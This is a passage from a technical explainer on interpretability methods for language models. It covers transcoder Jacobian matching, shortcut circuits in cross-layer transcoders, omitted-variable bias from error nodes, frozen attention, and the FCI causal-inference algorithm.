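| | Layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the training loss for the sum of squared differences between the matrices:

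‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of compute, so Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results. This compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small input change in a random direction. Averaged over many random vectors, the comparison gives the same penalty up to a constant.

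Comparing weights directly would not work as well, because different weights can describe the same mechanism. Reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither what the layer computes nor the Jacobian. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the feature for p, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated.

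A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty while keeping the feature for p. A feature just above its threshold adds almost nothing to the output but contributes its full slope to the Jacobian. Suppose we add the feature ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), which subtracts its activation from y₂ and y₃, and similar features for x₂ and x₃. At p, each has an activation of only 0.01, so the outputs fall from 1 to 0.98, but their slopes cancel all six unwanted entries and make the Jacobian exactly right. Raising x₁ to 1.1 changes only y₁, as it should. Lowering x₁ to 0.9 switches off the correcting feature, and y₂ and y₃ fall by 0.09 although they should not change.

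Olah observed a trick of this kind, in which features had large weights and very negative biases. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call it gradient masking. It works best when the sparsity loss penalises total activity, because barely active features then add very little to the loss. A tanh penalty reduces this advantage. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

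If the underlying model uses superposition, even a transcoder that follows the same mechanism should not match the model's Jacobian perfectly. Suppose an MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When only that feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response to the feature and nine weak responses that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would copy the side effects as well as the mechanism.

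Sparsity also limits how many independent directions a transcoder can respond to. Each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that the linear function an MLP computes around a given input has a relatively high rank.

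### Measurements in language models

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well two Jacobians agree by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two matrices for p give 0.58. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, the similarity between the transcoders' Jacobians and the MLP's appeared to fall as the transcoders grew, even though larger transcoders reconstruct activations better.

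They propose a different replacement, in which each unit applies a small linear transformation to its input instead of writing in one fixed direction. Its Jacobian can have a much higher rank than the number of active units. At the same sparsity, it matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew. They give addition as an example of what transcoders may miss. Transcoders learn a table of separate facts, such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", whereas other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. But the new units make attribution graphs more unwieldy, and the role of some units is unclear.

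The limit on rank does not explain all the disagreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similarity of only about 0.3 for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For comparison, they kept only as many of the MLP's most active neurons as the transcoder had active features. This gives the same limit on rank, but the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in late layers.

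Almost all the agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. On their own, these features scored as high as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Neuron features were also more reproducible. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred when training was repeated with a new seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. But most of the recurring features did not match a neuron when a different training method was used.

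A low score does not prove that the other features are artefacts, because by Olah's argument a real feature spread over many neurons would also match the Jacobian imperfectly. Transcoders may capture things that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". The example that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the right pair in 76 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But they are uncertain how far the underlying model represents such features.

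### Skipping a step

Olah expects that a transcoder that replaces one layer at a time can diverge only so far from the model's own steps, because it must produce the right result after a single nonlinearity. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory contents match after every step are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) relaxes this constraint. A feature that reads at the first layer can supply part of the tenth layer's output, so a single threshold can replace a long sequence of steps.

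Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated the problem with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. In logical notation, this is (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

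g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a is −1 and b is 1, then e is 0 and f is 1. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a and b differ, and g + h is 1 when c and d differ. The final answer, i, is 1 only if both sums are 1.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features at each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. A PLT cannot do this, because its first-layer features write only to the first layer. Their PLT learned second-layer features that read e, f, g and h, as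 the real neuron does.

A simplified version of the CLT's shortcut computes the answer in one step:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

Each term recognises one of the four true cases. Now take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 and intervene on the network and the shortcut in the same way:

| Intervention | Network's i | Shortcut's i |
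|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set e to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a to −1 but hold e at 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shortcut responds correctly when the input changes but fails whenever a researcher changes the intermediate result. A graph built on it would have arrows to the answer from the inputs but none from e, f, g or h.

### Why the loss favours shortcuts

The CLT's sparsity loss depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes to one layer with a decoder of length 1, writing to a second layer with another decoder of length 1 raises this length by 0.41, to √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. Using a new feature for the second layer would add 1. For ten layers, a single feature has a concatenated length of 3.16, while ten separate features have a total length of 10.

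The tanh in the loss widens the gap between the penalty for adding a decoder to an existing feature and the penalty for adding a new feature. With an activation of 1 and the constant c set to 2, a feature with one decoder has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96. A second decoder raises this to tanh(2.83) = 0.99, while a new feature would add another 0.96. TopK CLTs have no such penalty, so their loss doesn't penalize extra decoders.

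However, a shallow network may need many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. Ameisen and colleagues describe one reason in their study of addition. Suppose a feature adds contributions from two numbers and applies a threshold, and we want it to be active when, and only when, the numbers sum to 5. If it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The second pair of sums swaps the second numbers of the first pair, so the feature's preactivations have the same total for both pairs. If both are positive in the first pair, at least one must be positive in the second. A one-step replacement therefore has to divide the rule among several features that cover different cases.

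The shortcut in the toy network has few cases to cover, so it needs only four features to compute the answer, while the two-step method uses five neurons. If the network checked ten pairs instead of two, the two-step method would need 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true case would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for more complex inputs, which would push a CLT towards the real steps. But the sparsity loss does little to penalize a large table, since only one of its features is active at a time. The dictionary's size and how often each case occurs in training do limit the table, so shortcuts are most likely for common cases.

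Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths, so that writing to ten layers counts as 10 instead of 3.16. Jakob Hansen tried this in training CLTs for Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because in the example with c set to 2 it has nearly levelled off, and separate lengths raise the penalty for the second decoder only from 0.029 to 0.035. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would reduce the compute needed for training and prevent the longest jumps, but a CLT could still skip steps within the permitted range.

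### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same tendency in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a PLT under matching conditions, each with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLT, the number of active features was similar across layers, so the imbalance does not simply reflect GPT-2's activations.

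They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised passages, prompts they wrote and sentences from the internet. For each graph, they calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely token came from features up to a given layer. With PLTs, the total grew steadily with depth, whereas with the CLT nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2, because the two dictionaries came from different developers and may differ in more than their architecture.

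Both results would follow whether CLTs skip steps or work as intended. When a model carries the same information through many layers, a CLT should represent it once, at the layer where it first appears, and this also concentrates activity in early layers. Counting features by layer therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found another indirect sign in two public CLTs. Features that wrote a larger share of their output to later layers were less likely to resemble a neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They tentatively suggest that the links between layers do not follow the model's computation. However, a feature that several layers actually compute together might not resemble any single neuron either.

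### The software licence

Different transcoders can lead researchers to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT licence, a standard software licence, after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The model predicts the next word, "sell", with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Earlier features respond to the software-licence context and the phrase "and/or". Some direct connections from words in the licence may reflect memorisation. Lange and colleagues conclude that the model applies general grammar and adds a small correction for this particular text.

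The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that is active on the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph has no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. A researcher who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and was looking up the next word.

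Experiments on the verb features support the PLT's account. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Steering against the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a licence that the researchers had made up, the same steering moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The features therefore affect verb forms in text that the model cannot have memorised.

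These experiments do not show how much the verb features contribute to the unaltered prediction on the real licence. Steering can push a model into behaviour it would not otherwise produce, and the model might predict "sell" from memorised text even if its grammar features are also active. Lange and colleagues stress that nobody knows the true circuit. The model may use a shallow table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLT would have added steps that the model does not perform.

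### Whether correct predictions are enough

Some readers of this work doubted that different steps matter if the replacement still predicts the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should do well on such inputs but thinks faithfulness requires more. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their answers would never reveal the difference.

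The simplified shortcut for the toy network illustrates his point. It matches the network on the 16 training inputs and on every combination of values between −1 and 1, including fractions. Within that range, changing only the inputs cannot reveal the difference between the two, but setting e to 0 does. Larger inputs can also reveal it. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are equal, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

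Another objection is that a one-layer account seems acceptable because a single layer can solve this task. Lange replied that the network under study uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show researchers how that network reached its answer. A related objection is that the CLT may just have missed one feature in the licence example. Lange answered that such omissions should recur because the loss rewards them, and said that his team was working on further cases. The toy network shows that the loss can have this effect, but the licence example alone cannot show how common it is in practice.

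We can't tell from matching outputs whether the original model calculates an answer or recalls it, because those explanations differ only in their intermediate steps. If the replacement takes a shortcut that the original doesn't, it would also mislead anyone who planned to change the original's behaviour by editing one of those steps.

### Merged repeats and shorter paths

CLTs also have an advantage, because many of the steps they remove are repetitions. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. The PLT graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1. The average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for PLTs come from a capital analogy of this kind.

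Shorter paths are easier to read, and they leave fewer places for a trace to break. If a PLT dictionary lacks the feature for one step, a researcher can't trace the chain back past it. If each feature independently had a 90 per cent chance of being in the dictionary, a chain of seven would be complete only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), compared with 90 per cent for a single merged feature. With PLTs, the researcher would also have to recognise the seven Copenhagen features as versions of the same thing and group them by hand.

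The same prompt shows how merging can hide part of a mechanism. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over the following layers. The CLT graph shows neither interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the underlying model also has this pattern, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues distinguish two situations that look alike in a CLT graph. In cross-layer superposition, several layers contribute to the same feature without depending on one another's contributions, so they behave like one large MLP and can correctly be merged. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer transforms an earlier layer's output, so merging them is wrong. Because the same cross-layer decoders make both kinds of merging possible, Lange and colleagues suspect that current CLTs cannot merge layers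 in superposition without the risk of also merging the steps of a circuit.

The Copenhagen chain falls between these cases. If each feature activates the next, the layers depend on one another, so merging them changes the causal structure. But every step represents Copenhagen, and a researcher could reasonably consider that difference harmless. The exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features is harder to dismiss, because the intermediate step represents something new.

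### When the total effect survives

A graph can leave out a mediator and still be correct. When the school removed practice from its records, the direct effect of tutoring became 0.2, which was the correct total effect. A shortcut in a CLT can be accurate in the same sense if two conditions hold. Its output must equal the result of the real steps for every source value the claim covers. Anything else that influences the mediator must also either stay as it was in training or be part of the shortcut's input.

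The condition on other influences can fail, for example, when a mediator has the value ReLU(x + z − 1), the output copies it, and z is always 0 in the training text. A CLT can then learn the shortcut ReLU(x − 1), which gives the correct effect of x on that text. On a new prompt where x and z are both 1, the mediator and the output are 1, but the shortcut gives 0. Raising x by 0.5 raises both the true output and the shortcut's output by 0.5, so the shortcut gets this change right even though its output is wrong. Lowering x by 0.5 lowers the true output by 0.5 but leaves the shortcut's output at 0.

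When both conditions hold, a researcher can correctly claim that the source affects the output by a given amount. The claim that the effect is direct is still false, and so is any prediction about blocking or replacing the mediator. In the toy network, the graph gives the correct total effect of changing a, but a researcher who relied on it would expect the answer to stay the same if e were removed.

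Lange and colleagues recommend letting the earlier layer write its output but preventing the later layer from reading it. If the layers contribute independently to one feature, the behaviour should survive, but if the later layer depends on the earlier result, the behaviour should fail, as it does in the toy network. For the Copenhagen prompt, a researcher would hide the Copenhagen features from the layers that activate the Denmark features and check whether the model still answers "Denmark". The direction of the intermediate result also helps to interpret a failure. A result nearly perpendicular to the final one is a separate step and should have its own node, while one in much the same direction may repeat a feature already in the graph.

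## Missing features, error nodes and frozen attention as hidden causes

An attribution graph can also show the wrong feature as the cause of an effect because it leaves out part of what the network did. A researcher can record every activation, but anything outside the graph that drives two or more of its nodes still distorts it, just as family income distorted the school's records. This hidden cause may be a property with no feature in the dictionary, a reconstruction error held constant in the graph, or something that acts through a frozen attention pattern.

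### A feature the dictionary lacks

Suppose an MLP detects two properties of its input, s and u. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the MLP's output in some direction is s + u. When s is present, u is also present 80 per cent of the time. The transcoder has a feature that is active exactly when s is present, but no feature for u.

The true contribution of s is 1, but training gives the feature a larger write. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have no bias terms, so when s is absent the reconstruction is 0 whatever the feature has learned. Only the cases with s affect the write. In those cases the output is 2 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, and the write with the smallest squared error is the average:

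0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

This calculation ignores the sparsity penalty. Statisticians call the extra 0.8 omitted-variable bias. It equals the missing variable's effect (1) times the proportion of cases with the recorded variable in which the missing one is also present (0.8). Adding a bias term would not remove this bias. If u were also present in 20 per cent of the cases without s, training would set the constant to 0.2 and the write to 1.6.

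The same bias can create a false edge. If s and u write in perpendicular directions, the feature for s learns to write 1 in the direction of s and 0.8 in the direction of u. A later feature that reads only the direction of u then receives an edge from s, even though s has no effect on it.

On a prompt with both properties, the output is 2. The feature contributes 1.8 and the error node 0.2, so the graph appears to explain 90% of the output. The table compares the local replacement model's predictions with the real MLP's output after several interventions.

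| Intervention | Predicted output | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract the feature's write from the output | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove s from the MLP's input | 0.2 | 1 |
| Remove u from the MLP's input | 2 | 1 |
| Remove both from the MLP's input | 0.2 | 0 |

Researchers usually ablate a feature by subtracting its write. Here that experiment must agree with the graph, because it subtracts the same 1.8 that training put into the feature. It tests how later layers respond to the write, but not whether s produced it. To expose the bias, the researcher has to change s before the MLP reads it, leave u alone, and let the MLP recompute its output.

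The figure of 1.8 is instead the average fall in output, across all cases with s, when both s and u disappear. An intervention on an earlier cause of both properties would therefore produce roughly that fall, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

On prompts that contain s without u, the true output is 1, but the feature still writes 1.8 and the error node contributes −0.8. If error nodes repeatedly offset a large part of one feature's write, that write may include the effect of something else. This evidence disappears if u accompanies s in every training text, because the feature then writes 2 with no error.

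This bias differs from absorption, which moves a write between two features the dictionary does have. The bias is most likely when the dictionary is too small or too sparse to represent everything. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which SAEs with too few active features mixed correlated features together.

### Parents without parents

An error node has edges to later features but receives none. The "other causes" in the school's equations are in the same position, and they are harmless if they are independent of one another and of the recorded causes. Errors need not be independent, because the same activations determine both the features and what they miss.

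On a prompt where u is present, s is absent, and an earlier feature g produced u, the MLP's output is 1, and all of it comes from the error node. Removing g from the underlying model would lower the output to 0, but in the local replacement model the error stays at 1. The graph therefore has no path from g to anything that depends on u. If u persists in the outputs of several layers, each layer has its own error node, and the graph does not connect these nodes to their common cause.

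Error nodes carry a large share of the influence even in recent graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Its method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can have more. Over 100 prompts, the average completeness score was 0.902, meaning that errors supplied only about a tenth of the weighted input to each node. But the average replacement score was 0.617, so 38 per cent of the influence on the output started at an error node.

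The same CLT left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The unexplained share was largest in the middle layers. In a version with the same number of features at every layer, it was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19.

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained variance slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11 per cent of its value. At that rate, halving it would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, though their experiments covered only a fourfold range of sizes.

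The errors come from the learned dictionary, not from the method of drawing graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that graphs built on all of a model's MLP neurons have a replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. Those graphs have no error nodes, but they have far more active units, many of which are polysemantic.

In some graphs, error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals that asks for an office macro to search for passwords. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher cannot trace how the model recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the text is unlike the CLT's training data. But people trying to get past a model's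 safeguards often write unusual text on purpose, so errors may be largest on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain. In their review of replications, Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes were often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

### What the errors contain

SAE errors have a good deal of structure, so treating them as constants may do more harm than it would if they were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed this structure in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means the part of the activations that an SAE fails to explain. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the SAE's errors and tested it on held-out activations. Depending on the SAE, the map had an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72, where 1 means perfect prediction. A linear prediction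 of the error's squared length did better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

Errors also persist as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. They split each error into the part that the linear map predicts and a remainder they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. A curve they fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B levels off at about 19 per cent unexplained variance. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, but if transcoders have a similar floor, the estimate of a dictionary 76 times as large is optimistic.

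The linear part of the error probably contains many features that a larger dictionary would learn, and the nonlinear part probably contains fewer. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part and found modest differences. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part still affects the model's output, because leaving out either part harmed next-token prediction roughly in proportion to its size.

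Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the errors. A more powerful search for the best code lowered the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They could also predict 6 to 10 per cent of the total error at one layer from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. In a graph, this would give error nodes a few parents but leave most of their causes unknown.

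Training SAEs on a narrower range of text removes more of the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B and reported that the clinical SAEs had smaller errors, a larger share of which was nonlinear. A researcher studying one subject could therefore turn some error nodes into features by training a dictionary on that subject, though some error would probably remain.

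This evidence has limits. Shi and colleagues point out that predicting an error does not identify any features in it, and that the remainder is nonlinear only in the sense that a linear map fails to predict it. They also warn that researchers use "dark matter" for unexplained variance, for the share of a graph's influence that passes through error nodes, and for the share of prompts whose graphs give no satisfying explanation. These percentages measure different things and are not interchangeable. The experiments also concern SAEs, not transcoders, which have an extra source of error because they predict the result of a computation instead of copying an activation.

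### Frozen attention

Freezing the attention patterns hides whatever determined the attention weights. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier word and copies two features from it, with strengths of 10 and 5. The graph shows edges of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppose also that another feature, at the current position, directed the head to that word. Without it, the weight might have been 0.1 and the edges 1 and 0.5. That feature controls both edges, but the graph has no arrow for its influence.

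Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Models do this by induction. When a word appears a second time, certain heads attend to whatever followed it the first time and copy that. The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it shows that the model copied the name. It omits the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that the model chose this name because "Aunt" came before it.

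In a second example, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the letter B and from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information determined where it attended. In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

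Their experiments on the underlying model also held attention at its recorded values, so they could not reveal these omissions. As with the feature that writes 1.8, the test results match the graph partly because both depend on the same assumption.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head computes a score for each earlier position by comparing the residual stream there, called the key side, with the stream at the current position, the query side. The score is linear in each side separately. If each side is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs:

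score = Σ over query features i and key features j of aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here the a's are activations, the v's are the features' directions, and W is the head's QK matrix. Further terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features on each side, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, so the researcher ranks them and examines the largest.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can pass through a head at each of several layers. If a model has 10 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers has 11 options at each layer (one of the heads, or none), which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path along an edge then passes through at most one head, so the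 edge's total can be divided among the heads.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier carried the information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to remove the features in 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Freezing attention can therefore make an intervention look more powerful than it is in normal use.

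In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the context required a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other words, so the researchers could not work out how the model combined this information.

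In Kamath and colleagues' clearest case of a hidden cause, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both frozen-attention graphs, features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, with no obvious difference to explain why the answers are opposite. The difference is in the attention heads, where one set attends to "banana" when the stated colour matches and another set does so when it does not. When Kamath and colleagues changed yellow to red only in the query-side inputs to these heads, the answer switched to "No".

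The method has several costs:

- SAEs do not replace the MLPs, so edges through an MLP may again hold only for the current prompt.
- The formula explains scores, but attention weights also depend on competition between positions. If two positions each score 2, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the second rises to 4, the first falls to 0.12 although its own score has not changed. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.
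- Errors enter the scores as well as the edges, and the graph does not explain them in either place.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces. They attribute the attention score to these subspaces instead of to a long list of feature pairs.

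### Replacing or simplifying attention layers

Another approach is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Anthropic researchers described one such design, the multitoken transcoder, on their Transformer Circuits Thread. Each of its features activates at a source position and affects other positions through its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This gives each feature a single pattern, even if the original model used several heads for the same computation. But the patterns still come from the original model, so researchers also need the pairwise scores to explain them.

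Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream after trying multitoken transcoders and SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. With both of the earlier methods, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Replacing more of the network therefore let the graphs explain more kinds of computation, but with a larger part of each computation left unexplained.

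Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces a model's attention heads with thousands of simpler ones. Each writes in a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that these heads are about as interpretable as SAE features and include cleaner versions of known types, such as induction heads. Neuronpedia's Qwen3 graphs use Lorsa heads as their attention features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives no replacement scores for these graphs, so it is unclear whether they avoid the build-up of errors that Kamath and colleagues encountered.

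A researcher can also change the model instead of the method. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves most attention connections at zero. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. In one example, five heads did the work of more than forty in the ordinary model. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task in another way.

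### Leaving an arrow undecided

Causal inference has a method for data that may have hidden common causes. Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed the FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference) in the 1990s. It does not assume that the recorded variables include every confounder, and instead of a single graph it returns a summary of all the graphs that fit the independences in the data. Each link has one of these forms:

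| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, but they share a latent cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may cause B, share a latent cause with it, or both |
| A o–o B | The data leave both ends undecided |

FCI starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent when some of the others are held fixed, and then uses the pattern of removals to work out directions. In the school's original records, tutoring, practice and marks remain correlated whatever is held fixed. FCI would therefore keep all three links and leave every end undetermined, so its output would allow both rival models.

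Adding variables can settle whether tutoring affects marks. Suppose the school runs two independent lotteries, one for tutoring vouchers and one for bus passes to the tutor, and leaves practice out of the analysis. If family income affects neither tutoring nor marks, the lottery results are unrelated to marks among pupils who had the same amount of tutoring, and FCI returns a definite arrow from tutoring to marks. If family income affects both, pupils who got that much tutoring without winning will tend to come from richer families and have higher marks. The lottery results are then still linked to marks among pupils with the same amount of tutoring, and FCI leaves the link between tutoring and marks undecided.

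Attribution graphs could use the same notation. The order of layers and tokens already rules out backward effects, so an arrow's direction is rarely in doubt, but it is still uncertain whether the source affects the target or shares a hidden cause with it. As a claim about the underlying model, each edge should therefore start as s o→ t and become s → t only when an experiment shows that changing s alone changes t. The false edge from s to the feature that reads only u would fail this test. If s and u occur together because of a common cause, that edge should be written s ↔ t.

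FCI is a poor fit for these graphs. It needs many observations of each variable, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. It also assumes causal faithfulness, which tends to fail when some variables exactly determine others, as they do in a network. If B is a function of A, B cannot vary once A is held fixed, so it appears independent of everything else even if it directly causes the next step. FCI also takes its variables as given. When a dictionary lacks u, the feature for s already contains part of u's effect, and no choice of arrows between the existing features can separate them.

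Researchers have an advantage over the school because they know where the hidden causes enter and can switch them on and off. They could suppress an early feature in the underlying model twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to respond. Any difference between the results must come from changes in the attention patterns. They could also hold the MLP errors at their recorded values or let them change with the intervention. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, removing the second "Aunt" should have a much larger effect when attention is free.

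Such a comparison measures how much influence a hidden path has for that prompt, but it does not identify what information the path carries. If an error node carries a large effect from an early feature, the researcher can add an arrow from that feature to the node, but the node still has no label. To separate s from u, the researcher needs a way to change one without the other, such as a pair of prompts that differ only in u or a dictionary with a feature for u.

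## Effects that cancel or stay below a threshold

Even a graph with no hidden causes can mislead when one feature influences another by two routes that offset each other. Suppose later layers need a quantity u. A feature m carries u, but the direction it reads overlaps with the direction of another feature, s, so m also picks up −0.6 of s. A later feature t adds the missing part back:

m = u − 0.6 × s

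t = m + 0.6 × s

Feature s raises t by 0.6 directly and lowers it by 0.6 through m. Its total effect is zero, and t always equals u.

### What independence tests and ablations miss

Causal faithfulness rules out such exact cancellations. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* quotes the formal definition by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, under which a causal graph and a probability distribution satisfy faithfulness if every conditional independence in the distribution follows from applying the causal Markov condition to the graph. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are held fixed.

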